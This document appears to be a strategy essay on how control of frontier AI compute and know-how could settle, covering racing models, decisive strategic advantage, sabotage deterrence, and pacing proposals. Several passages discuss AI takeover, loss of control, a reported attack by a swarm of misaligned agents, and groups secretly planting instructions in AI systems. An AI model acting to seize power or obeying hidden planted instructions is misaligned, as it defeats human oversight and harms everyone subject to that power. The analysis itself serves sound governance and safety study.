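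Governments might abuse these powers. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government slow down every developer except one it favoured. The June order named a single company's models, and the government reportedly had no plans to put similar export controls on comparable ones, which shows that the risk is real even if nobody intended favouritism. Chan and colleagues suggest several protections, including giving the other branches of government better AI tools and giving civil society timely access to AI that can detect unlawful uses. These protections need to exist early, because a court or parliament that gets its tools after the executive has used its own may be too late.

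### Whether states will dominate

The best evidence that states will dominate is how easily the government got Fable withdrawn. One department sent a letter, and a company that disputed the facts and the legal process obeyed within hours. A developer can't move its data centres abroad in six months, and its staff and bank accounts are within easy reach of the government. Officials don't need to understand a model to have it switched off. As AI gets more powerful, governments will also have stronger reasons to intervene.

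Deciding when to switch a model off is much harder than switching it off. In June the government and Anthropic disagreed about a model that the public had already used, and an unreleased one would be harder to assess. METR's assessment of Anthropic took eleven weeks with the company's cooperation. A government that began a similar study on the first day of a six-month transition period would have about three and a half months left when the results came in, and the company might have replaced the models by then.

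The Commerce Department acted three days after Fable's release. Legislatures are slower, and better fit the comparison in Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* between political institutions and Treebeard, Tolkien's slow-speaking tree. But the officials who can act quickly may not want to. Kessler told Congress that he did not think more regulation meant more national security. Parekh writes that in September the US and Chinese governments both left it to the companies to decide whether to slow down.

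Foreign competition also makes it risky for a government to use these powers for long. Stopping its leading developer for 18 days loses little, but stopping it for six months could let a rival country that is six months behind catch up. Amodei's plan limits any slowdown among democracies to the lead that American companies have over authoritarian states. A government could reduce this risk by taking over the developer and letting the research continue, but it would then need the company's know-how as well as its obedience.

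In a six-month transition period, a few executive officials in the countries that host the data centres would probably have the advantage, provided they recognise what is happening. Parliaments and courts would have little say unless they had acted beforehand. Most other governments would also have little say. A European regulator, for example, can keep a model off the European market but can't shut down a data centre in Texas. Over 18 months, legislatures could pass emergency laws and judges could block some orders. Over ten years, governments would have time to train their own experts and build their own data centres, so a company probably couldn't keep control without the support of at least one powerful state.

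## How control could settle

Control of frontier compute and know-how could settle in four ways. One developer or state could dominate, a few could hold a stable balance, a government could take charge of the industry, or rivals could make a binding agreement that fixes their shares. In each case, control is settled only if no rival can change who has it by buying, building, hiring, copying or passing laws.

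### Four end states

To dominate, a developer or state would have to close all of these routes to every rival. For a company, the law is the hardest route to close, so it could dominate only if it controls its government or can count on that government's lasting support. For a state, the main problem is foreign chip building. A state that already controls the world's supply of advanced chips could dominate before superintelligence. Anyone else would probably need superintelligence first, because nobody today can stop every foreign factory and every spy.

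A balance between several holders is stable only if each can protect what it has and none can outgrow the others. Equally good AI isn't enough, because two companies that are level on every benchmark but bid for the same chips are still competing, and either could pull ahead. Stability is hard to reach while progress accelerates, since a small lead then grows into a large gap in capability. It gets easier once AI is so near its limits that further research brings little, probably well after superintelligence.

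A government can take charge of its own country's developers long before superintelligence is built. This settles who has control at home, but it doesn't give the government control of rival countries' chips and models. Control could therefore be settled within a country in weeks but remain contested worldwide for years.

An agreement fails the test if one party can cheat and get ahead before the others respond. According to Lawfare, *AI 2040*, a policy roadmap by Kokotajlo and others, proposes that the United States and China be very open about their AI research so that neither feels it has to race. Openness makes cheating easier to detect, but until the parties can also stop it, an agreement is more like a truce. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) suggest that advanced AI could let two countries verifiably build a treaty's limits into their automated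 armed forces, or have an AI they both trust enforce the treaty.

| End state | Hardest route to close | Before superintelligence | After superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| One developer or state dominates | Law for a company, foreign chip building for a state | Only with control of the chip supply | Possible with a large enough lead |
| A few hold a stable balance | Building, because small leads can grow | Unlikely while progress accelerates | More likely once progress levels off |
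| A government takes charge | Foreign rivals' chips and models | Possible at home, rarely worldwide | Worldwide only if the state also dominates |
| A binding agreement fixes shares | Secret building and research | Possible as a truce | Possible if the parties can enforce it |

One end state can lead to another. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe two routes to a world government. Either one country or coalition outgrows everyone else, or the major powers reach an agreement. Control may also remain unsettled. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) includes an outcome in which AI progress runs into bottlenecks, competitors soon catch up and existing governments cope.

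### The argument for a decisive strategic advantage

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage in 2014 as a lead in technology and other resources big enough for "complete world domination". He argued that a project's chance of gaining one depends on how long takeoff lasts. In past races for strategic technologies such as nuclear bombs and satellites, the leader was typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. If takeoff lasts days, a project with such a lead will finish before its nearest rival starts. If takeoff lasts decades, several projects will probably go through it together. The first project to finish could use its superintelligence to disable the others and make its lead permanent. Bostrom also thought an AI would be more likely than people to use such an advantage, because doubt, limited ambition and trouble coordinating often hold people back.

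Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that a takeoff lasting years could have the same result. The argument has three steps:

- Since the Industrial Revolution, the strongest country has several times been able to defeat the whole world of 30 years earlier. The best warships of 1850, for example, were obsolete by 1860.
- If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between three years and about four months is worth as much as those 30 years.
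- An AI project could keep such a lead, because leaks and spying would not speed up nearly as much as research.

Kokotajlo gave at least a 30% chance that a single project would be able to take over the world in such a takeoff. He later withdrew the third step, because a lead measured in months shrinks when shared progress speeds up. He still defended the first two steps in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. He also thought that a company doing 30% of the important research at the start of a multi-year takeoff would probably get a decisive advantage. If the company could gain control of the US government through lobbying and other political work, it would not have to defeat the government in a war.

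On Kokotajlo's scale, the six-month lead that many experts give the United States over China would be worth five years if progress were ten times faster, and 50 years if it were 100 times faster. Only the 50-year lead would be decisive. The historical comparison may overstate the leader's advantage. A country 30 years ahead in 1900 had better ships, guns and factories, while an AI developer might be 30 years ahead in software and have the same factories as everyone else.

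### The case against racing

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) challenges the view that a country should rush to build AGI because the winner will dominate. Its first objection is that capability may rise in many small steps, none of them decisive. AI at level 30 might be able to overpower a rival at level 15 but not one at level 29. In that case, whether the first country to reach superintelligence dominates would depend on how far behind the others are. The paper cites Ding and Dafoe, who doubt that AI will quickly bring military dominance, since strength in war depends largely on having many of the most important weapons.

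Close followers are the next obstacle. If each advance takes more resources than the last, catching up takes fewer than leading, especially when a follower can train on the leader's outputs. A follower can also steal the leader's model. On a common five-level security scale, people generally put AI companies at level two or three, while stopping the best-resourced states takes level five. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think no fix could close that gap within a few months, so in a six-month transition period the leader would have to rely on whatever security it had at the start. Finally, an intelligence explosion fast enough to create a huge lead would also make people more likely to lose control of the AI, in which case no country would have the advantage.

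They don't consider these points conclusive. Small steps protect a follower less if progress accelerates, because a lead of a few months then spans many steps. Theft helps only briefly if the thief has fewer chips. *Possibilities and Implications of the Multi-AI Competition* (Wu, 2022) points out that a leader also can't disable a rival it doesn't know about.

To show what this means for a country's choice, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum assign rough values to the outcomes of a race between two countries. The first column of numbers reflects how supporters of racing see the choice, and the second includes Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's corrections for catastrophic risk and for the lower chance of dominance.

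| Outcome for a country | Supporters of racing | After the corrections |
|---|---|---|
| It races and the rival does not | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 |
| The rival races and it does not | 0 | 0 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant choice. But even with the corrected values, racing is never worse than holding back. It is equally good if the rival holds back and better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on their claim that a country's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. With these numbers, restraint has to cut the chance that the rival races by more than a third, for instance from 90% to below 60%. They warn against relying on the exact values, but this condition shows why they emphasize cooperation and deterrence so much.

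### The nuclear monopoly of 1945 to 1949

The United States tested the first atomic bomb in July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own in August 1949. For those four years, only the United States had the world's most powerful weapon, yet it did not gain lasting control.

By the test used here, control of the atomic bomb was never settled, because the Soviet Union could both build weapons and copy American ones. It had its own scientists and reactors, and spies gave it the design of the American plutonium bomb. The United States also misjudged how long its lead would last. In mid-1949, American intelligence thought the Soviet Union would most likely have a bomb in 1953.

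The US nuclear monopoly was probably not a decisive advantage. The United States had only about nine bombs in mid-1946 and 50 in mid-1948, while the Soviet Union had a very large army in Europe. The United States could have threatened to destroy any Soviet nuclear programme, as some people urged at the time. Instead, in 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, which would have created an international authority over nuclear technology. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, partly because the United States would have kept its bombs until the system was working. The two countries eventually reached a balance based on deterrence.

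Kokotajlo takes the four-year delay before the Soviet bomb as evidence that a project can keep a lead even when spies get in. But if everything went ten times faster, a Soviet-style catch-up would take less than five months. The larger difference is that the American lead did not compound, because bombs don't help to design better bombs, whereas a lead in AI research might. A superintelligence might also disable a rival's programme without killing anyone, so its owner would have less reason to hold back. But a thief can run stolen model weights at once, while Soviet scientists who had the design of the bomb still needed years to produce the plutonium.

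### Why factories could keep the contest open

A superintelligence would start with the factories, power stations and robots that already exist. Some researchers expect an industrial explosion to follow the intelligence explosion, with machines building more machines at an accelerating pace. *The industrial explosion* divides this growth into three stages. First, AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Then robots replace the workers, and the stock of robots and factories doubles about once a year. Finally, manufacturing uses extremely small machines.

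This loop is slower than the one in software. According to *The industrial explosion*, AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, but robot technology probably takes one to four years. Robots also take longer to build more robots than an AI takes to improve its successor. In an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post AGI growth*, Damon Binder estimates how fast an economy could reproduce itself if labour were free. He gets a doubling time of about a year, even with heavy regulation.

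Today's robot industry is far from that. Epoch AI's *How fast could robot production scale up* finds that output doubles about every three years on average across types of robot, and can't grow much faster until new factories open. The supply of one type of precision gear limits production of humanoid robots to about 500,000 a year, roughly 30 times current output. A thirtyfold increase would take almost 15 years at the average rate, or five years if output doubled annually.

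A country that comes second in software could therefore come first in industry. Suppose that it has three times as much industrial capacity as the software leader, and that robot industries double every year in both countries. It could start 19 months after the leader and still draw level:

log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 years.

If better AI cut the leader's doubling time to nine months, and both started at the same time, the leader would need almost five years to catch up. Superintelligence would exist throughout, but nobody could be sure who would end up with the most chip plants.

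Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?* discusses whether an authoritarian state could lose the race to AGI and still come to dominate industry. MacAskill and Moorhouse give two reasons it might. Such states can make people save and reinvest more, and they may be more willing to ignore environmental rules. However, the state that won the race could use its allies' factories or deny its rival access to its best AI.

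### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

A country might gain a decisive advantage without fighting anyone. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the idea that after AGI, output can pay for more AI and robot labour, which produces more output. Bigger economies might then grow faster, according to

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − k·Y₀·t),

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and k·Y₀ is the initial growth rate. Take two blocs with 60% and 40% of world output, and let them start out growing at 6% and 4% a year. The larger bloc's share reaches 69% after ten years, 86% after 15 and 98% after sixteen and a half. As with leads in capability, most of the gap opens at the end.

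A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest if the other countries trade among themselves. The United States produces about a quarter. Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and Forethought estimates that a similar rise could take the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

Technology spreads, and Forethought finds this the most convincing objection to the idea that one country could outgrow the rest of the world. Most workers and factories are outside the United States, so American companies would make the most money by having their AI direct work in, say, German factories. The new robots would then be in Germany, where others could learn to build them. A government could forbid such sales, but that would mean giving up income and acting against its own companies. Forethought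 concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop technology from spreading. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* replies that leaks and spying happen at human speed, so even a small country with a head start of years, or perhaps months, could outgrow the world if nobody attacked or blockaded it.

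A single company would find this much harder. In Forethought's example, a company with a monopoly on frontier AI acquires $1 trillion of factories and machines and has nine months before a rival catches up. The rest of the world has about $400 trillion. To overtake it in time, the company would have to double its factories and machines every month, bringing them to $512 trillion. At one doubling a year, it would need more than eight and a half years. Forethought thinks a company is unlikely to succeed, but that success is "strikingly" close to plausible. It later raised its estimate because AI after an intelligence explosion might design machines that copy themselves much faster.

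RAND's Center for the Geopolitics of AGI has modelled when an economic lead fades and when it locks in. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, compares two blocs. In the simplest case, with plenty of hardware, a lead can grow even without an intelligence explosion if

β · ρ > λₓ · λ_z.

Here β is how strongly wider use of AI improves the technology, and ρ is how strongly better technology widens its use. The two λs are the rates, written as positive numbers, at which rivals close the gaps in technology and in use. If those rates are 0.15 and 0.2 a year, their product is 0.03. The lead then grows if β and ρ are both 0.2, since their product is 0.04, but fades if both are 0.15, since their product is about 0.02. Scarce hardware doesn't necessarily help the follower, because the leader can spend its extra income on buying more of it.

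Sytsma's simulations produce both outcomes, but how often each occurs is weak evidence of how likely it is. Nobody has measured β or ρ, so the model draws both from the whole range between 0 and 1. Their product averages 0.25, while the highest product of closing rates in the model's ranges is about 0.11. The simulations are more useful for showing that a follower gains much more by acting while the gap is small, and achieves little by acting once an intelligence explosion drives the gap.

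Even a large economic lead could end when the leader reaches the limits of technology and other countries catch up. Forethought argues that resources in space could prevent them from catching up. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that claimed most of the rest while it was ahead could stay ahead permanently.

### Sabotage between states

A state that expects to lose may attack the leader while it still can. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose using this threat as a deterrent, which they call mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Under MAIM, no state would try to build superintelligence if every state expected rivals to disrupt such a project, first by secret sabotage, then by open cyberattacks, and as a last resort by striking its data centres.

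Deterrence of this kind could freeze the contest before superintelligence, but it would not settle control. Each side could still build chips and improve its methods, and would refrain only out of fear. An attack that destroyed the leader's compute could also reopen a contest that seemed over. It would do less damage to the leader's know-how, since copies of the weights could be stored elsewhere.

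Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think the idea deserves study but see several weaknesses. Better algorithms and chips don't depend on a few huge data centres, so progress would continue and might eventually make them unnecessary. Cyberattacks have rarely done severe, targeted damage even in wars between capable states, and AI may make projects harder to hack. If sabotage stopped working, only missiles would be left, and a state might fire them because it wrongly believed that a rival was training a dangerous model. Deterrence also fails if one side doesn't realise that the other considers its project a mortal threat. But a race could lead to war too, and they can't tell whether deterrence or a race is more dangerous.

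The length of the transition matters too. In a six-month transition, a rival would have to detect the project, decide it was dangerous and attack within weeks. Over several years, the rival would have time to issue warnings and negotiate, but the leader would also have time to disperse and protect its data centres.

### Seizure of power by a small group

A few people inside the leading company or government could also win the contest. MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that even dictators now depend on soldiers and officials who can refuse orders. AI and robots that did those jobs might obey one person. The danger could come from a head of state, the company that built the systems, or someone who secretly put instructions in them. Chan and colleagues add that people with secret access to the best AI could use it to persuade key decision-makers.

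Such a group could act before superintelligence, because a takeover by people who already hold power requires less from AI than a takeover by AI alone. The group could then control superintelligence when it arrived and stop anyone else from using it to undo the takeover. Seizing power could also remove the main obstacle to one country outgrowing the rest of the world, which is that its sales abroad spread its technology. Forethought notes that a group in full control of a country could ban those sales, even if the ban made most citizens poorer.

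Such a takeover may not be easy. Chan and colleagues think that giving other people access to AI could help preserve checks on power. Ding and Dafoe's point about the number of weapons also applies to coups, because an automated army needs robots that may take years to build, and until then soldiers can still refuse orders. But a group with enough influence over existing institutions may not need an army, and it has less to fear from rivals' AI if its own is far ahead. A takeover in one country would still leave control contested worldwide unless that country was already dominant.

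### Opportunities that close early

Some of these outcomes are much easier to influence before anyone knows who will win. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that people can't leave everything except AI safety to a future superintelligence, and give three reasons why some opportunities disappear before it arrives.

Early rules can last a long time. The most recent significant space treaty has stayed in force almost unchanged for nearly 60 years. Countries are now setting norms for autonomous weapons and may make major new agreements on outer space around 2027. New rules could determine whether a later grab for resources in space is illegal, and if it is, other countries would have a reason to stop it in time.

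Institutions and their leaders also take time to change. Treaties can take years to negotiate, and political leaders and chief executives usually serve for years. If the transition takes six months, most of the people in charge at the start will still be in charge at the end, so an ordinary election or board meeting held beforehand may decide who controls superintelligence.

The third reason is that rivals have the most to gain from sharing power while either could still win. Suppose the United States and China each have an even chance of winning, and agree that the winner will keep 80% of the world's resources and give the loser 20%. Each can expect 50% on average, the same as without a deal, but neither risks ending up with nothing. If one side later becomes 95% sure of winning, the deal gives it an average of 77% instead of 95%, so it has much less reason to sign. An early deal is useful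 only if the winner can't break it, so the two countries would have to work out how to enforce it while both still wanted it.

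## How the expected length changes developers' choices

Developers have to decide how to use their chips, money and lead before they know how long the transition period will last or how long control will stay contested. Many of these decisions involve giving something up now for a gain later, so they depend on how much time a developer thinks is left. A developer that expects both periods to last six months has more reason to hurry than one that expects both to last ten years. A third developer that expects superintelligence in six months but a ten-year contest over factories would have the first one's reasons to hurry, but it would also need customers and investors afterwards.

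### Chips and money

Chips that serve customers earn money to buy more chips. Suppose a developer moves 100,000 chips from research to customers, and each earns enough in a year to buy half a new chip, which arrives a year later. After three years, the new chips have replaced the ones taken from research, and from then on research has more chips than it would have had otherwise. A developer that expects the contest to last ten years can wait for this, but one that expects it to last six months would serve just enough customers to pay its bills and use the rest of its chips for research.

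A developer that is unsure how long the transition will last has a reason to keep serving its customers until the evidence for a short transition is strong. If the transition does turn out to be short, the developer can move the chips that serve them to research within weeks, whereas winning back customers it had dropped would take longer.

Safety research also needs compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses the 18-month path from the Automated Coder to TED-AI. At the start, capability research gets 50% of compute, customers 45% and safety 5%. The paper assumes a 75% chance of losing control of AI on this path, based on a judgement by the AI Futures Project. If safety gets 14.8% throughout, at customers' expense, the chance falls to 58%. If safety instead gets 25.8% for about the first 12 months, then 5% again, customers lose the same amount overall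 but the chance falls to 52%, because early safety knowledge protects every later stage.

Gan also asks whether the chips for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The answer is nearly the same whether the path takes nine, 18 or 36 months. It depends more on how much of the compute already goes to research. If that share is above 64%, the chips should come from research. This advice is for a regulator that wants to limit customers' losses, and a developer in a race might choose differently.

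The expected length also affects when developers raise money. A developer that expects the contest to last six months should raise all its money beforehand, because a share sale can take months and money raised late can only be used to outbid others for existing chips. It should also prefer long leases. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic leases Google's TPU chips for five years from a company set up to borrow money and buy them. If the contest ended six months into such a lease, about 90% of the payments would remain. A developer that expects ten years can raise money in stages, selling fewer shares at a higher price each time, though investors may lose interest.

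### Releasing models and publishing methods

A developer that expects the contest to last six months has good reason to keep its best model for its own research, unless it needs a release to attract investors. If a rival needs three months to train an imitation of a released model, it has the imitation for half of the contest, and the sales revenue would arrive too late to buy many chips. In a ten-year contest, a three-month copying delay matters little, and a developer that sold nothing would probably run out of money.

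Publishing a method helps rivals at once, while the developer waits longer for benefits such as recruits and other people's improvements. A developer that expects a short contest therefore has more reason to keep its capabilities methods secret. But sharing safety methods makes a disaster less likely whoever wins, and the case for sharing them is strongest when rivals have no time to find them on their own.

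If every developer published all its capability findings immediately, they might all slow down. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, Gan shows that nobody could then get ahead, and each developer's research would add to a danger they all shared in full. Each would therefore choose the pace best for the group. This works only if every developer publishes everything immediately. A delay would give the publisher a head start again, and a developer that published alone would give away its lead without removing its rivals' reason to race.

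### Cutting safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how competition can push developers into taking large risks. Each of n teams has a random capability between 0 and μ and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A working AI is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival's AI works, a losing team gets 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The solution is a Nash equilibrium, in which no team can do better by changing only its own choice.

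If two developers have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.5 and μ is 1, the stronger one wins in every case below, but its safety level depends on what the two know.

| What each developer knows | Winner's safety level | Risk of disaster at e = 1 | Risk at e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ / (e·n) | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability, x | x / (e·n − e + 1) | 60% | 47% |
| Both capabilities, which differ by Δ | Δ / e | 70% | 40% |

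In the last row, at e = 1, the weaker developer has nothing to lose and would drop all precautions to win, which would give it a score of 0.5. The leader can raise its safety level only to 0.3 before its score falls below 0.5. At e = 0.5, the weaker developer would rather let a fairly safe rival win than take a large risk itself, so the leader can be twice as careful.

Adding a third developer usually raises the risk. At e = 1, with the leader's capability and μ unchanged, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if no developer knows any capability, including its own, and from 60% to 73% if each knows only its own. An exception occurs when developers know only their own capability and μ is large, because only weak developers then take risks, and adding developers makes a weak winner less likely.

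The model doesn't include time, but the expected length of the contest can affect μ, which measures how much capability matters compared with cutting corners. Suppose full precautions delay a developer by six months. Then μ is 0.5 if a short contest leaves developers at most three months apart, and 4 if a long one can leave them up to two years apart. For two developers with e = 1 that know each other's capability, the average risk is 83% in the short contest and 23% in the long one.

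### When developers can respond to each other

Armstrong and colleagues found that information about capabilities usually increases the danger. But the teams in their model choose only once, so they mainly use the information to judge whether cutting safety would benefit them. When developers can respond to each other, seeing a rival's progress sooner can reduce the danger.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two companies that can adjust their speed as they go. Disaster becomes possible when the more advanced company gets ahead of a safety threshold, which rises steadily. If the danger beyond the threshold is low, the companies can't keep to a safe pace. If it is moderate, they may race or keep to a safe pace, depending on what each expects of the other. If it is high enough, they can keep to a safe pace no matter how long they take to notice cheating.

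For the moderate case, suppose a year at top speed multiplies a company's own profits by 7.4 and cuts its rival's by 83%. The safety threshold rises at half the companies' top speed, exceeding it carries a 26% chance of disaster per year, and the companies discount future profits at 30% a year. Under Fudenberg and Koh's formula, pacing is sustainable if each company's progress becomes visible within about 10.6 months. If everything happened four times as fast, the limit would be under three months. A delay that is harmless in a long transition could therefore end an agreement in a short one. Evaluators working inside the companies would shorten the delay.

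Trust also affects whether companies stop. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models companies that can't restart once they stop. If each thinks its rival is probably the type that never stops, both continue until disaster. With moderate trust, they may stop immediately or race forever. Detecting sooner whether a rival has stopped can do harm at first, because each company risks less by waiting for the other to stop, but very fast detection makes stopping work again.

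### The size of the prize

A race for a large prize makes companies accept danger that they would reject as a group. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard*, Gan models three companies that share the risk of catastrophe but compete for a commercial prize. Each accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces total hazard by at least

N·r + κ·(N − 1)·π.

N is the number of companies, and r is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. κ measures how much a month's head start improves a company's chance of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. With three companies, κ = 0.075 and π = 0.5, the result is about 8.3% a month. If one rule bound all three, speed would no longer help a company win the prize, and they would accept a month's delay for a reduction of 0.25%.

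| Who competes, and how | Compute for capability research | Time from Automated Coder to TED-AI | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four or five companies race | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Two companies race | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three race for a prize worth a quarter of the industry | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| Three compete, but speed does not affect who wins | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
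| Three follow a common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Three follow a common rule with at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |

One company's restraint achieves much less than a common rule. If one of three companies adopts the 0.06% share alone, the others reduce theirs only to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe is still 57%.

Companies also race harder when they expect a shorter path, which can make the transition shorter still. If putting half their compute into research would get them to TED-AI in nine months, they put in 95% and get there in seven. If it would take 36 months, they put in 33% and take 39. Gan assumes the same total danger in both cases, so each month near a dangerous model is riskier on the short path, and getting through that period quickly is more valuable.

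The direction of these effects is more informative than their size, because nobody has measured κ or the 75% chance of catastrophe. If that chance were 25%, the common rule would reduce it by 21 percentage points instead of 69.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) also finds that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more companies moves resources from safety to speed. When the number of companies exceeds a critical level, they race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them.

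### Spending a lead on safety

A leader can pause capability research until its rival catches up and use the time for safety. By Gan's figures, if compute doesn't grow during the pause, a three-month pause at the Automated Coder reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 66%. The same pause at the halfway point in capability, about three months before TED-AI, reduces it only to 72%. By then, less of the danger lies ahead, and the leader spends the pause running a more dangerous model. A late pause might still be better if stronger AI made safety research much more productive, an effect Gan's main version leaves out.

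Whether the leader should pause depends on how much pausing would lower its chance of winning. Suppose it shares its safety findings, so that the chance of catastrophe is the same whoever wins. In a six-month contest, a three-month lead might give it a 90% chance of winning, which would fall to 50% if it used up the lead. In a ten-year contest, using up the same lead might lower its chance only from 55% to 50%. The table uses the payoffs from Armstrong and colleagues and the same two catastrophe figures, 75% and 66%, for both contests.

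| Contest | Enmity | Value of keeping the lead | Value of spending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 1 | 0.23 | 0.17 |
| Six months | 0.5 | 0.24 | 0.26 |
| Ten years | 1 | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Ten years | 0.5 | 0.19 | 0.26 |

A leader that expects control to stay contested for ten years should spend the lead in both cases. One that expects six months should spend it only if its enmity, meaning how bad it thinks a rival's victory would be, is below about 0.62. A longer lead makes restraint easier. If pausing for three months lowered a leader's chance of winning only from 95% to 90%, pausing would be better even at an enmity of 1.

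### The argument over racing

The case for racing is strongest if the transition is short and the winner would dominate everyone else. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who wrote in 2024 that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". A six-month transition would be too short to negotiate and verify a treaty, and a country that falls behind may never catch up. Supporters of racing add that safety researchers need the most capable models, both to study and to use as assistants, so slowing AI development would also slow safety research.

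Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that safety would still gain from a slower pace. If development goes half as fast, researchers have twice as long with each generation of AI before a more dangerous one replaces it. Tests for dangerous abilities are of little use to a developer that would lose too much by stopping when a model fails them. Even AI that did exactly what its owners wanted wouldn't solve every problem, because a losing country might start a war to stop the winner.

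Supporters of racing can answer that a determined rival would create most of these dangers anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a country should do if its rival were certain to race, because they think no rival is certain to. They also argue that no race to AGI had begun when they wrote, since governments were investing little and researchers still moved between leading companies and countries. This is better evidence about governments than about companies, whose spending on AI has since grown greatly.

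Part of the disagreement is about whether the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma* rejects that description and lets readers enter their own probability of doom. That probability matters even with the supporters' values given earlier, where racing alone was worth 4 to a country and mutual restraint 3. If racing alone carries more than a 25% chance of a catastrophe worth 0, its value falls below 3, and a country that trusts its rival to hold back should hold back too. If it expects the rival to race, it should still race. The problem is then mainly one of trust, and a short transition leaves little time to build it.

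### What developers did in 2025 and 2026

Some company leaders have said that they would slow down if others did. Fudenberg and Koh report that at Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every competitor joined. Amodei of Anthropic agreed but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's October filing for its share sale to mean that it would pace development only as part of an industry-wide effort. A month later, though, Anthropic delayed a training run on its own. Mowshowitz also describes Anthropic's core business plan as using AI to improve AI, and notes the company's warning that it would lose to rivals if this failed.

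The expectations behind other decisions have to be inferred. Gan calculates from the filing that at least 62% of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025, and 73% in the first half of 2026, went to something other than paying customers. Demand exceeded what the company could supply, so Gan infers that it valued research above the extra revenue. A developer expecting a short contest would do the same, but research can also bring benefits over many years, and the figures include compute used to serve free users. At OpenAI, research instead fell from about three quarters of compute spending in 2024 to roughly half in 2025, which may mean that the company expected a longer contest or just that it had more customers to serve.

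Anthropic's finances fit the expectation of either a short or a long contest. Mowshowitz reports that it had raised $141 billion, still had $131 billion, and had made compute commitments of roughly $800 billion. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) gives a lower figure for its planned spending. Raising money well before spending it suits a developer that expects a short contest, but commitments this large suggest that Anthropic also expects to need compute for years.

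SpaceX's deal to rent computing power to Anthropic is worth $1.25 billion a month and runs until May 2029. Either company can end it with 90 days' notice, according to a SpaceX filing quoted in Willison (2026). A developer that expected a decisive six-month race would be unlikely to rent chips to a rival, so SpaceX probably expected a longer contest or needed the income. If SpaceX changed its mind at the start of a six-month transition, it could take the chips back about halfway through.

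Developers have cooperated more on safety measures than on limiting speed. In September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside audits. It has no penalties and doesn't limit the pace of AI development, so in Gan's model it leaves the reward for speed unchanged. If the audits led companies to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of their compute, they would also race harder and put the other 75% into capability research. The modeled chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 54%, compared with 4% if a common rule also set their speed.

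## How much time deliberate slowdowns add

Pacing means slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. In September 2026 Dario Amodei hoped it would add "an extra year or two" before AI became critically dangerous. The most concrete measure he has proposed since would add about four months. Longer delays are possible but require limits on chips as well as models.

### Amodei's essays and Anthropic's commitments

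Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and the July attack on Hugging Face showed what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet. He thought a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about alignment (making AI pursue the goals its developers intend). Senior employees of several developers had already asked for government support in their July statement.

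*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a possible law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, outside evaluators inside companies, a speed limit on AI self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit would be a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a new model may help develop its successors, and a government agency could extend it.

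Anthropic took two smaller steps on its own. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. It also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve alignment and the security of its weights. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that the company would extend the delay if necessary.

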